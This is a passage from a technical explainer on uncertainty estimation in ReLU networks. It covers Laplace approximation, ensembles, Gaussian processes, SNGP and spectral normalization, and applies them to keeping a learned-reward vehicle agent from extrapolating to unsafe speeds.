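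For the vehicle, we can work the condition out exactly. Suppose the demonstrator always drives at speed 8 and earns 7 per step, while the optimal agent drives at 12 and earns 9. For a vehicle with a top speed M above 12, the largest error is 2.5·(M − 12). After rescaling the features so that the weights meet the theorem's requirement, they differ by 1.5·(M − 12) per step. Multiplying the whole condition by 1 − γ turns the totals into rewards per step:

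2 > 1.5·(M − 12) + 5·(M − 12)

This condition holds for top speeds up to about 12.3. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the agent beats the demonstrator it learned from at any top speed between 8 and 13, and does worse than the demonstrator only above 13.

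## Weight uncertainty and ensembles

A cautious agent maximises the lower confidence bound R − k·u instead of the reward R. If R keeps rising in a straight line, as the speed reward does above speed 10, this agent stops accelerating only if k·u eventually rises faster. Engineers mostly compute the uncertainty u either by putting a probability distribution over one network's weights or by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. With both methods, u usually ends up growing in a straight line too, so whether the agent stops depends on whether the slope of k·u is greater than the slope of R.

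### The Laplace approximation

Training produces one value for each weight, although other values may fit the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes the plausible values with a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on the trained weights. Its spread comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss, summed over the training examples, rises steeply when a weight changes, the data leaves little doubt about that weight. For a single weight,

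variance = 1 / (curvature + 1/σ0²)

The prior variance σ0² describes how far from zero the weight could plausibly be before anyone has seen data. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix (the Hessian). Adding the prior term to the Hessian and inverting the sum gives the covariance matrix Σ.

Judges chose speed 10 over speed 6 in 88 of 100 comparisons. For the slope of the reward, the curvature is 100·0.88·0.12·4², or about 169. With a wide prior, the standard deviation is 1/√169, or about 0.08, the same as the standard error of the slope. For the volume of a horn that was silent in every run, the curvature is zero, so the variance stays at σ0².

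If the weights are uncertain, so is the gap between two logits. The prediction is then the average of the sigmoid over all plausible gaps. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this average for two-class networks, using an approximation from the early 1990s:

confidence ≈ sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + (π/8)·v))

Here m is the mean of the gap and v is its variance. The approximation works because a rescaled sigmoid is almost identical to the cumulative normal curve, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula.

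The version that takes the least compute treats only the output weights as uncertain. If φ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and μ is the vector of trained output weights, then m = μ·φ and v = φᵀΣφ. To treat all the weights as uncertain, Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the network's output as linear in small weight changes. Then v = dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights.

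At the end of a ray, the activations grow in proportion to the distance t, so m grows like t and v like t². The 1 under the square root soon stops mattering, and t cancels:

limit of the confidence = sigmoid(√(8/π)·|s| / σ_s)

In this formula s is the mean slope of the gap along the ray, σ_s is the standard deviation of that slope, and √(8/π) is about 1.6. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a bound that holds in every direction. For uncertain output weights, the limit is at most

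sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of trained output weights and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The bound is below 1, but if the data determines even one combination of weights very precisely, it can be extremely close to 1.

In the fruit example, the gap was 5w − 2 for a weight of w kilograms. Suppose the slope of 5 has a standard deviation of 2 and the constant is known exactly. As the weight increases, confidence then approaches a limit of sigmoid(1.6·2.5), or 98.2%. Confidence for the suitcase falls from almost 100% to 98.1%, but confidence for the 1 kg melon falls from 95.3% to 86.7%, so the classifier is still more confident about the suitcase than the melon. Lowering the limit to 60% would require a standard deviation of about 20, which would also reduce confidence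 for the melon to 56%.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising σ0² lowers confidence on all inputs, familiar and distant. They therefore choose σ0² to balance accurate, confident predictions on held-out data against uncertain predictions on noise images. The choice doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because a mean gap of zero gives 50% for any v, so engineers can apply the method to a finished network without losing accuracy.

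### Tests on enlarged noise

For the two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues took the two classes of each image dataset that were hardest to tell apart. They then multiplied images of uniform noise by 100, far beyond the valid pixel range. The table gives the average confidence:

| Two classes from | Test images, normal | Noise × 100, normal | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Noise × 100, last-layer Laplace |
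|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

Confidence on the noise fell from 99–100% to 51–68%, where 50% is ideal. Temperature scaling left it at 96–100%. However, the new networks are probably underconfident on the ordinary test images, since they make the same decisions as before with much lower confidence. The noise test is also somewhat biased towards the method, because uniform noise had already been used in setting σ0².

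With all the classes of each dataset and noise multiplied by 2,000, the results were less uniform. Kristiadi and colleagues compared the last-layer method with two versions that treat every weight as uncertain. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, and the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of them in a compressed form. Average confidence on the noise was:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
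|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 99.9% | 17.4% | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| All layers, diagonal | 84.9% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| All layers, Kronecker-factored | 55.6% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method was the best of the three on three datasets but failed on MNIST, where a noise image got lower confidence than a real digit in only 9.6% of comparisons. This conflicts with the researchers' summary that all the Bayesian methods performed well on such noise, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only two classes. The method probably failed because the output weights had too little spread. It still gave ordinary digits 98.4% confidence, and with a small σ_s the limit is close to 1.

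Treating every weight as uncertain fixed the MNIST network's overconfidence, but it is slow. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace, and 151 seconds with Kronecker-factored Laplace over all the weights.

Part of the computation goes to sampling. The average of a softmax over Gaussian logits has no exact formula, so programs usually draw many random sets of logits and average the results. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class and dividing each by their sum. This lets it apply the two-class approximation to each class. Predictions then take less computation, but the variance still grows only with the square of the distance.

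### Infinitely many bends

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining overconfidence, which it traces to the finite number of ReLU units. Past the network's last bend, no more units can switch on, so its variance can only grow quadratically.

Suppose instead that there is a unit ReLU(x − c) at every location c from 0 upwards, each with its own small random weight. At input x, the units with bends beyond x output zero. A unit at c below x contributes (x − c)² times the variance of its weight. Adding up these contributions gives

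variance = σ²·(integral of (x − c)² from c = 0 to c = x) = σ²·x³/3

The growth is cubic because more units are active farther out and each contributes more. In the limit of infinitely many units, the random weights define a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function, the cubic spline kernel, has long been used in statistics.

Kristiadi and colleagues mirror it to cover negative inputs and add it to a trained network that already has Gaussian weights. They centre and scale the data so that it lies near zero, where the added variance is tiny (at x = 0.1, x³ is 0.001). The addition has zero mean, so it leaves the network's mean output unchanged and needs no retraining. With N inputs, they average the one-input variances, because multiplying them would give zero whenever any input was zero. A single extreme input therefore always raises the variance,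 but by only 1/N as much as it would alone.

Far from the data, each mean logit grows like t, but its standard deviation now grows like t^1.5. The approximate prediction divides each logit by a number that grows at the same rate as its standard deviation, so every adjusted logit shrinks like 1/√t, falling by about half when the distance quadruples. The softmax therefore approaches 1/K for each of the K classes, whatever the slopes were. If we add a variance of 10·(w − 1)³ to the fruit classifier for weights w above 1 kg, its confidence falls to 62% for the suitcase and 52% for a one-tonne object.

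In tests that scaled up real images, the networks with last-layer Laplace never quite reached uniform confidence and stayed farthest from it on MNIST. The extended networks reached it after moderate scaling.

The cubic term does little just outside the data. To improve results there, Kristiadi and colleagues also added it to the network's hidden features, which may be unusual even when the raw input is not. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

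| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Laplace with cubic term | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The improvement is large on MNIST and modest elsewhere. The extended networks were slightly less well calibrated on familiar images when σ² was set partly using noise images, because a single σ² per layer can't produce high variance on unfamiliar inputs and low variance on familiar inputs near them.

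### A cautious agent with five reward models

Developers have applied the same methods to learned rewards. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to the small set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a language model. The method gives each response a Gaussian distribution over rewards, centred on the usual prediction, and lowers the reward to penalise uncertainty. According to the overview in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), other designs give reward models probabilistic outputs or combine several models in an ensemble.

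An ensemble covers a wider range of solutions than the Laplace approximation, which describes only the surroundings of a single trained network. Ulmer and Cinà note that ensemble members often end up at quite different solutions. Each member is still a ReLU network, however, and its output follows its own straight line far from the data.

Suppose five reward models agree up to speed 6, where each predicts a reward of 6. Above that, their slopes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Slopes estimated from only about 15 comparisons between speeds 6 and 10 would differ by roughly this much. The mean slope is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so

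mean reward = 6 + 0.5·(x − 6)

standard deviation = 0.2·(x − 6)

With k = 2, the lower confidence bound is 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 at speed 10 and 53 − 37.6 = 15.4 at speed 100, so the cautious agent prefers speed 100, where the true reward is −167. An agent that used only the most pessimistic of the five models would make the same choice, because that model predicts 6.8 at speed 10 and 24.8 at speed 100. Dividing by four instead of five when computing the variance, as statisticians often do, wouldn't change the choice, because the bound at speed 100 would still be about 11, which is higher than the bound at speed 10.

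We can derive a general condition from the ray lemma. Beyond the last bend of all the members, member i predicts

R_i(tv) = s_i·t + a_i

Let s be the mean of the slopes and σ_s their standard deviation, and let a and σ_a be the same for the constants. The standard deviation of the predictions at distance t differs from σ_s·t by at most σ_a. The lower confidence bound therefore stays within k·σ_a of

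(s − k·σ_s)·t + a

If s is greater than k·σ_s, the bound rises without limit and a cautious agent goes as far as it can. If s is less than k·σ_s, the bound eventually falls. In the example, s is 0.5 and k·σ_s is 2·0.2 = 0.4, so the agent speeds up.

The same ratio s/σ_s determines the limiting confidence under the Laplace approximation. Here the ratio is 2.5, so as speed increases, the predicted probability that the higher speed is preferred to speed 10 approaches 98.2%. An agent with k = 2 keeps going in any direction where this limit is above 96%.

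More data from familiar speeds makes the problem worse. With 100 comparisons between speeds 6 and 10, the standard deviation of the slopes would be about 0.08, and the bound at speed 100 would rise from 15.4 to about 38, even though no judge has seen that speed.

Raising k above 2.5 reverses the preference but makes the agent too timid. Adding cubic variance works better. The last column but one of the table uses k = 2 and adds 0.01·(x − 10)³ to the variance above speed 10:

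| Speed | Mean reward | Bound, k = 2 | Bound, k = 3 | Bound, k = 2 with cubic variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 12 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | −7 |
| 100 | 53 | 15.4 | −3.4 | −121.9 | −167 |

With k = 3, the agent stays at speed 6 and gives up the well-supported reward at speed 10. With the cubic term, it drives at about 12.2, where the true reward is 8.6.

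The cubic term removes the condition on the slopes altogether. Measure t from the edge of the data, where the mean reward is a, and let q·t³ be the added variance. The total variance is at least q·t³, so the bound is at most

a + s·t − k·√(q·t³) = a + t·(s − k·√(q·t))

The bracket is negative for every t above s²/(k²·q) and keeps falling as t grows. The bound therefore goes to minus infinity for any positive k, no matter how steep the mean slope is or how closely the members agree.

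The bound can start to fall only after the true reward is already low. With a coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.01, it peaks at a speed of about 22.6, where the true reward is about −12. The training data looks the same under both coefficients, so choosing one requires knowing how quickly the reward might bend at high speeds. The agent also has to use the uncertainty. The cubic term doesn't change the mean reward, so an agent that maximises R alone still drives at top speed.

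Rewards learned from comparisons add another difficulty, because they are determined only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to the rewards of one of the five members leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but raises the standard deviation at speed 6 from 0 to 4. Before measuring disagreement, the designer has to remove such offsets, for example by shifting the members so that they all give the same reward at a familiar speed.

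A small ensemble can fail to penalise changes in features that never varied in training. Take the 100 features with random weights of typical size 0.1 again, and give each of the five members its own set of weights. Because there are more features than members, some combined change in the features raises all five rewards at exactly the same rate. A move of length 10 in that direction adds about 4.5 points to every member's reward. Because the increase is the same for all five, no value of k counteracts it. An agent that optimises the bound over many features searches for such directions. With weight decay, all the members instead give these features almost no weight, so their disagreement no longer shows that the features are untested. The Laplace approximation keeps a variance of σ0² for each of these weights.

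### Doubt about a weight and doubt about the shape

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses features that never occurred in training. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no meaningful weight for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through lava.

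Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environment she had in mind. The true reward is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ lists the features of a route, such as the number of grass squares. The probability of each possible set of weights is

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ_0) / Z(w)

Here φ_0 is the average feature list of the routes that the written reward produces in the training environment, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) accounts for the other rewards she could have written. In a training environment without lava, the lava feature is zero for every route. The lava weight then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so its distribution stays as wide as before, while the weights for dirt and grass become more certain.

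Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then sample weights from this distribution, and the robot chooses the route whose lowest reward under any of the samples is highest. Averaging over the samples instead would make the uncertainty irrelevant, because with a linear reward it is the same as using the average weights. The worst-case method works better if the robot finds the worst sample separately for each step. A sample then only has to give a low reward to one kind of terrain, whereas for a whole route a single sample would have to give low rewards to every kind at once.

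In simulations with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when neither the designer nor the robot had a lava detector, only 50 sensor readings per square. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the reward from these labels, which are a non-linear function of the sensor readings.

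The worst case also depends on what counts as a reward of zero. The best results came from assigning zero reward to the average features of the training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) likewise describes comparing each state with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

Like lava, the horn has a weight that could be positive or negative, so using it lowers the reward in the worst case and the agent leaves it alone. But the worst-case method fails on speed. If the sampled weights for speed lie between 0.2 and 0.8, driving faster raises the reward even under the lowest weight. The agent is unsure how much a unit of speed is worth but certain that every unit is worth the same, which is false for the true reward above speed 12.

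Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes a good approximation of the true reward. They point out that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wants. Similarly, no single weight on speed can describe a reward that rises and then falls as speed increases.

We can represent uncertainty about the reward's shape as uncertainty about a weight by bringing back the extra unit that switches on at speed 10. This unit adds b·ReLU(x − 10) to the reward, with b uncertain around zero. As with the lava weight, the data doesn't determine b. If b has a standard deviation of τ and is independent of the first slope, the standard deviation of the slope above 10 becomes √(0.2² + τ²). For k = 2 and a mean slope of 0.5, the bound eventually falls if τ is greater than 0.15. One possible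 bend is therefore enough for this reward, but a steeper mean slope would need a larger τ. The extension of Kristiadi and colleagues includes a possible bend at every location, so its uncertainty eventually grows faster than the mean reward, however steep the slope.

This kind of caution also keeps a system away from unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. For the vehicle, the uncertainty about b suggests collecting a few more comparisons at speeds just above 10, which would show whether the reward bends there.

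## Output layers that measure distance, and spectral normalization

The Laplace approximation and ensembles keep a ReLU network's linear extrapolation and add a margin of uncertainty to it. Designers can also replace the last layer with radial basis function (RBF) units, so that the prediction itself depends on how close an input is to the training data. Each RBF unit stores a point, called its centre. Its output is largest there and shrinks towards zero as the input moves away in any direction.

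### How far is far enough

Hein and colleagues analyse a classifier with one centre at each training input, x_1 to x_N. Its logit for class k is

f_k(x) = α_k1·exp(−γ·‖x − x_1‖²) + … + α_kN·exp(−γ·‖x − x_N‖²)

Training sets the weights α_k1 to α_kN, and γ determines how narrow each bump is. If r is the distance from x to the nearest training input, no exponential can exceed exp(−γr²), so the gap between any two logits is at most α·exp(−γr²). Here α is the sum of the absolute differences between two classes' weights, for the pair of classes where this sum is largest.

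If every gap is at most log(1 + Kε), all K class probabilities lie within ε of 1/K. Solving for the distance gives

r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities within one percentage point of 50%. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises this distance only to 3.3, because it depends on α only through a logarithm. The width of the bumps, which is set by γ, matters much more. With γ = 0.01 and α = 10, the distance is 25.

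Hein and colleagues write that people already knew this qualitatively, though they could not find a reference. They describe proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

An RBF reward also returns to a fixed level far from the data, but it is a single number, while a Gaussian process gives a margin of error as well.

### A Gaussian process for the vehicle's reward

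Before any measurements, a Gaussian process gives the reward at every speed the same prior mean m and prior standard deviation σ. A kernel then specifies how strongly the rewards at two speeds are correlated. The RBF kernel uses

correlation = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. Speeds much closer together than ℓ have almost the same reward, and speeds several length scales apart are practically independent. After exact measurements y at the training speeds, the reward at speed x has

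mean = m + ρᵀC⁻¹(y − m)

variance = σ²·(1 − ρᵀC⁻¹ρ)

The vector ρ contains the correlations between x and the training speeds, and the matrix C contains the correlations among the training speeds. Far from the data, every entry of ρ approaches zero, so the mean approaches m, the variance approaches σ², and the lower confidence bound approaches m − k·σ.

Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) report in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that engineering designers have fitted Gaussian processes in place of computationally demanding simulations since the early 2000s. They mostly use the variance to choose which simulation to run next, within fixed design limits, so their models rarely have to extrapolate far.

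For the vehicle, let m be 4.6 and σ be 2.4, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at speeds from 0 to 10. Suppose ℓ is 4 and we have two exact measurements, a reward of 6 at speed 6 and a reward of 8 at speed 10:

| Speed | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Bound, k = 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 14 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
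| 20 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 | −167 |

The cautious agent stays at speed 10. Even an agent that ignores the uncertainty speeds up only to about 10.6, where the mean peaks. But with the five-member ensemble, a cautious agent with the same k preferred speed 100.

The bound never falls below −0.2, whereas with a cubic variance it would fall without limit. If the vehicle's familiar options all had rewards below −0.2, a cautious agent would choose speed 100. The designer can prevent this by lowering m or raising k. For a reward learned from comparisons, the designer must first fix the reward's overall level.

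The length scale matters as much as the prior mean. Suppose ℓ is 40 and σ is 24. The prior's typical slope, σ/ℓ, is still 0.6, so the measured slope of 0.5 is unremarkable under both priors. But slopes now persist over much longer distances, and the bound keeps rising to 9.8 at a speed of about 19, where the true reward is −5. The cautious agent chooses that speed, even though the bound eventually falls to −43.4 at higher speeds. We can't determine the right length scale from two measurements.

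### The output layer of SNGP

An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. The RBF kernel also generalises poorly when applied directly to high-dimensional inputs. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) avoids both problems by placing an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's learned features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments.

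Both papers justify the method with a worst-case argument. Suppose we score a classifier on all possible inputs, and an opponent picks the labels of the unfamiliar ones to make its score as bad as possible. For common scoring rules, the best prediction is then

P(class) = P(class if familiar)·P(familiar) + (1/K)·P(unfamiliar)

To use this formula, a model needs to estimate how familiar an input is, and Liu and colleagues propose using the input's distance from the training data. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, they concede that the uniform prediction is conservative. For example, a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained on trucks wasn't chosen by an opponent, so it is sensible for the classifier to lean towards "truck".

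They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the input's average distance to the training data. Suppose half the training speeds are 0 and half are 10. Speeds 0 and 5 both have an average distance of 5, so the definition, taken literally, requires the same uncertainty for both, although only speed 0 is in the data. A Gaussian process with a short length scale is more useful here. Its variance depends mainly on the nearest training inputs, so it is higher at speed 5 than at speed 0.

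Let h be the vector of features in the last hidden layer. SNGP computes D further numbers from it, with D = 1,024 in the experiments:

φ_i = √(2/D)·cos(w_i·h + b_i)

The weights w_i come from a standard normal distribution, the phases b_i are random angles, and training changes neither. These numbers are called random Fourier features. To see their purpose, take the inner product of the φ vectors of two inputs. Each term contains a product of two cosines, and

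2·cos A·cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

The second cosine averages to zero over the random phases, and the first averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) over the normal weights. The inner product therefore approximates an RBF kernel with length scale 1, and a linear layer on top of φ approximates a Gaussian process. Each logit is β·φ, and ordinary gradient descent trains β together with the hidden layers.

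The uncertainty comes from a Laplace approximation over β alone. With two classes, the covariance matrix Σ follows from

Σ⁻¹ = I + sum over the training examples of p·(1 − p)·φφᵀ

where p is the predicted probability for that example. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute it. The variance of the logit is then v = φᵀΣφ, which is about 1 for an input unlike anything in the data.

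The factor p·(1 − p) makes the variance depend on the classifier's confidence as well as on distance. Suppose 1,000 training fruits have nearly identical features. If the classifier gives each one a probability of 90%, their factors add up to 90, and the variance near those features is about 1/91, or 0.011. If it gives each one 99.9%, the factors add up to only about 1, and the variance is about 0.5. A classifier that is very confident about its training data therefore shows a smaller difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

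SNGP then divides each logit by √(1 + (π/8)·v), as in the last-layer Laplace method. When v is at most about 1, the divisor is no more than 1.18. A gap of 6.9 between two logits would fall to about 5.9, and confidence would fall from 99.9% to 99.7%. Most of the drop in confidence far from the data must therefore come from the mean logits returning to zero. Multiplying the kernel by an adjustable amplitude rescales the variance and acts much like a temperature, so Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the amplitude on held-out familiar data.

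The same layer can output a reward. With a squared loss, β·φ is the predicted reward and v is its variance, up to a constant. An agent can then maximise the lower bound as before.

### What finitely many random features leave out

The influence of a training example fades to zero with distance in an exact Gaussian process, but not in the random-feature approximation, whose cosine features keep oscillating. With 1,024 random features, the inner product between a distant input and a training input fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. A training example that produces a logit of 10 nearby therefore contributes roughly 0.3, positive or negative, far away, and the contributions from many examples can add up.

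In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues compared this approximation with an exact Gaussian process. Away from the data, the exact process returned to a mean of zero with high variance. The approximation behaved similarly but with periodic ripples.

The approximation has no limit at infinity because, along a straight path through the feature space, a finite sum of cosines eventually returns arbitrarily close to any value it has already taken. With a thousand random frequencies, that return would be extremely far away, so this matters more for the theorem than in a vehicle. The output is also bounded, because every cosine stays between −1 and 1.

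The finite number of weights also affects the variance. Each logit has only 1,024 uncertain weights, and if the training data is varied enough to determine all of them, the variance is low at any distance from the data. An exact Gaussian process doesn't have this problem because it has infinitely many features.

### Why distance must survive the hidden layers

The output layer measures distance between features, so it can only respond to differences that the hidden layers preserve. Suppose the vehicle's reward model has one hidden feature,

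h = ReLU(10 − x)

For speeds from 0 to 10 this loses no information, since x = 10 − h, and the model can fit the training data perfectly. But h is zero at every speed above 10, so the Gaussian process gives speed 100 the same prediction as speed 10, a reward of 8 with hardly any uncertainty. This is called feature collapse. Even an exact Gaussian process can't correct it, because it receives the same input for both speeds.

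The ray lemma shows exactly when this happens far from the data. In a ReLU network, the features themselves eventually follow a straight line,

h(tv) = t·s + a

If the slope vector s has any nonzero entry, the features move away from all the training features, and the Gaussian process returns to its prior. If s is zero, the features and the prediction stop changing. Ordinary training does not prevent s from being zero.

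SNGP addresses this with residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x and are common in image networks and transformers. A correction has strength c if it changes the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of c:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ c·‖x − x′‖

The block outputs x + g(x). By the triangle inequality, the distance between two outputs is at least the distance between the inputs minus the distance between the corrections, and at most the sum of the two. One block therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, and L blocks multiply them by a factor between

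(1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L

For ten blocks the limits are:

| c | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

The upper limit keeps tiny changes in an input from causing large changes in the features. The lower limit is positive whenever c is below 1, which prevents feature collapse. The features must then keep changing along a ray, so s can't be zero.

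Spectral normalization enforces the limit c. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At every training step, the method estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the estimate. Because a ReLU never increases distances, a correction with one weight matrix and one ReLU then has strength at most c.

A positive lower limit can still be very weak. With ten blocks at c = 0.5, inputs one unit apart may be only 0.001 apart in the features. The correlation in the output layer falls below 0.01 when the features are about 3 apart, so in the worst case the input would have to move about 3,100 units from the data. At c = 0.1, the worst case is a little under 9 units.

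The guarantee fails at c = 1. For example, the correction g(x) = ReLU(−x) has a weight of −1 and therefore a spectral norm of 1, but the block x + g(x) maps every negative x to zero.

Implementations nevertheless use values of c above 1, such as 6. With c = 6, ten blocks have an upper limit of 7^10, or about 280 million, and no lower limit. One reason for using larger values is that a strict limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which makes the network less expressive and can reduce accuracy. Another, which Liu and colleagues give in the 2020 paper, is that dropout and batch normalization can rescale a block, so the right c for a given network may differ from the theoretical value.

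The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Images with 3,072 values can't be mapped to 640 features without losing some of the differences between them. The 2022 paper calls strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice, and aims for approximate preservation. So in the networks people train, spectral normalization encourages the features to preserve distances but doesn't guarantee it.

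### Spectral normalization without the new output layer

Spectral normalization alone does not exempt a network with a linear last layer from the certainty theorem, because the network is still a ReLU network. Normalization only caps the slope of the gap between two logits at (1 + c)^L times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Suppose normalization reduces the slope of the fruit classifier's gap from 5 to 0.5 and leaves the gap of 3 at 1 kg unchanged. Confidence then reaches 99.9% at 8.8 kg instead of 1.78 kg. The 30 kg suitcase has a gap of 17.5, so the classifier still labels it a melon with more than 99.99999% probability. Similarly, halving the slope of the speed reward would halve the reward gained at high speeds, but the agent would drive just as fast.

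When c is below 1, normalization even removes one of the exceptions to the theorem. Confidence may not approach certainty if the features settle at a constant, but the lower limit keeps the features from becoming constant.

Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on a half-moons dataset with 500 points per class, using a network of 12 residual layers. With normalization and a linear last layer, confidence stayed high far from the data. With a Gaussian process layer but no normalization, the uncertainty still largely followed the decision boundary, probably because the hidden layers had discarded information that wasn't needed to tell the classes apart. Among the networks they plotted, only the one with both parts produced an uncertainty map similar to that of an exact Gaussian process.

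### DUQ, DUE and a density-based classifier

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) is closer to the original RBF networks. It learns a centre for each class in the feature space, scores an input by its closeness to each centre, and uses the highest score as the confidence. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to 1, so an input far from every centre can have low scores for all classes.

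To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty whenever the gradient of its output with respect to the input is much larger or smaller than 1. This penalty is applied at the training inputs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the gradient far from them. Liu and colleagues also object that in a residual network the penalty can push the corrections towards zero, so that the blocks just copy their input.

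Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) keeps the spectral normalization of SNGP but approximates the Gaussian process with a limited set of learned points, called inducing points, that summarise the training data. Each point has an RBF kernel around it, so its influence fades with distance, unlike that of SNGP's random cosines. In the one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the output of such a process depended on where the inducing points were. It didn't return to zero within the plotted range, although the kernel forces it to zero once the features are far from every inducing point. They add that a more modern version might behave better, and that these methods still need too much compute for tasks with very many classes.

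Meinke and Hein's classifier leaves the ReLU network alone and applies the worst-case formula directly. It estimates how common an input is among familiar data and among unfamiliar data, using mixtures of Gaussian densities, and computes P(familiar) from the two. Suppose familiar fruits have weights with a mean of 0.5 kg and a standard deviation of 0.25 kg, and unfamiliar objects have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 kg. If both kinds are equally common overall, a 1 kg object is familiar with a probability of 73%. The probability of melon then falls from 95.3% to

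0.73·95.3% + 0.27·50% ≈ 83%

At 2 kg the network's own confidence is 99.97%, but the familiar density is practically zero there, so the combined prediction is 50%. It stays at 50% for the suitcase. This works whatever the network outputs, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the familiar density falls much faster than the unfamiliar one.

Feature collapse can't undermine this guarantee, because the densities apply to the input, not to learned features. But distance between raw images is a crude measure of how different their contents are. The same idea would work for a reward. If we multiply R(x) by P(familiar) and add a low fixed reward times P(unfamiliar), the result approaches the low reward far from the data, because a Gaussian density shrinks faster than any linear function grows.

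### How much the parts contribute in tests

In the 2022 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested whether they were less confident on unfamiliar images. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the unfamiliar image got lower confidence than the familiar one, averaged over ten runs. Both ensembles have ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images |
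|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.6% | 89.3% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Spectral normalization only | 94.5% | 89.4% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 96.4% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 79.7% |
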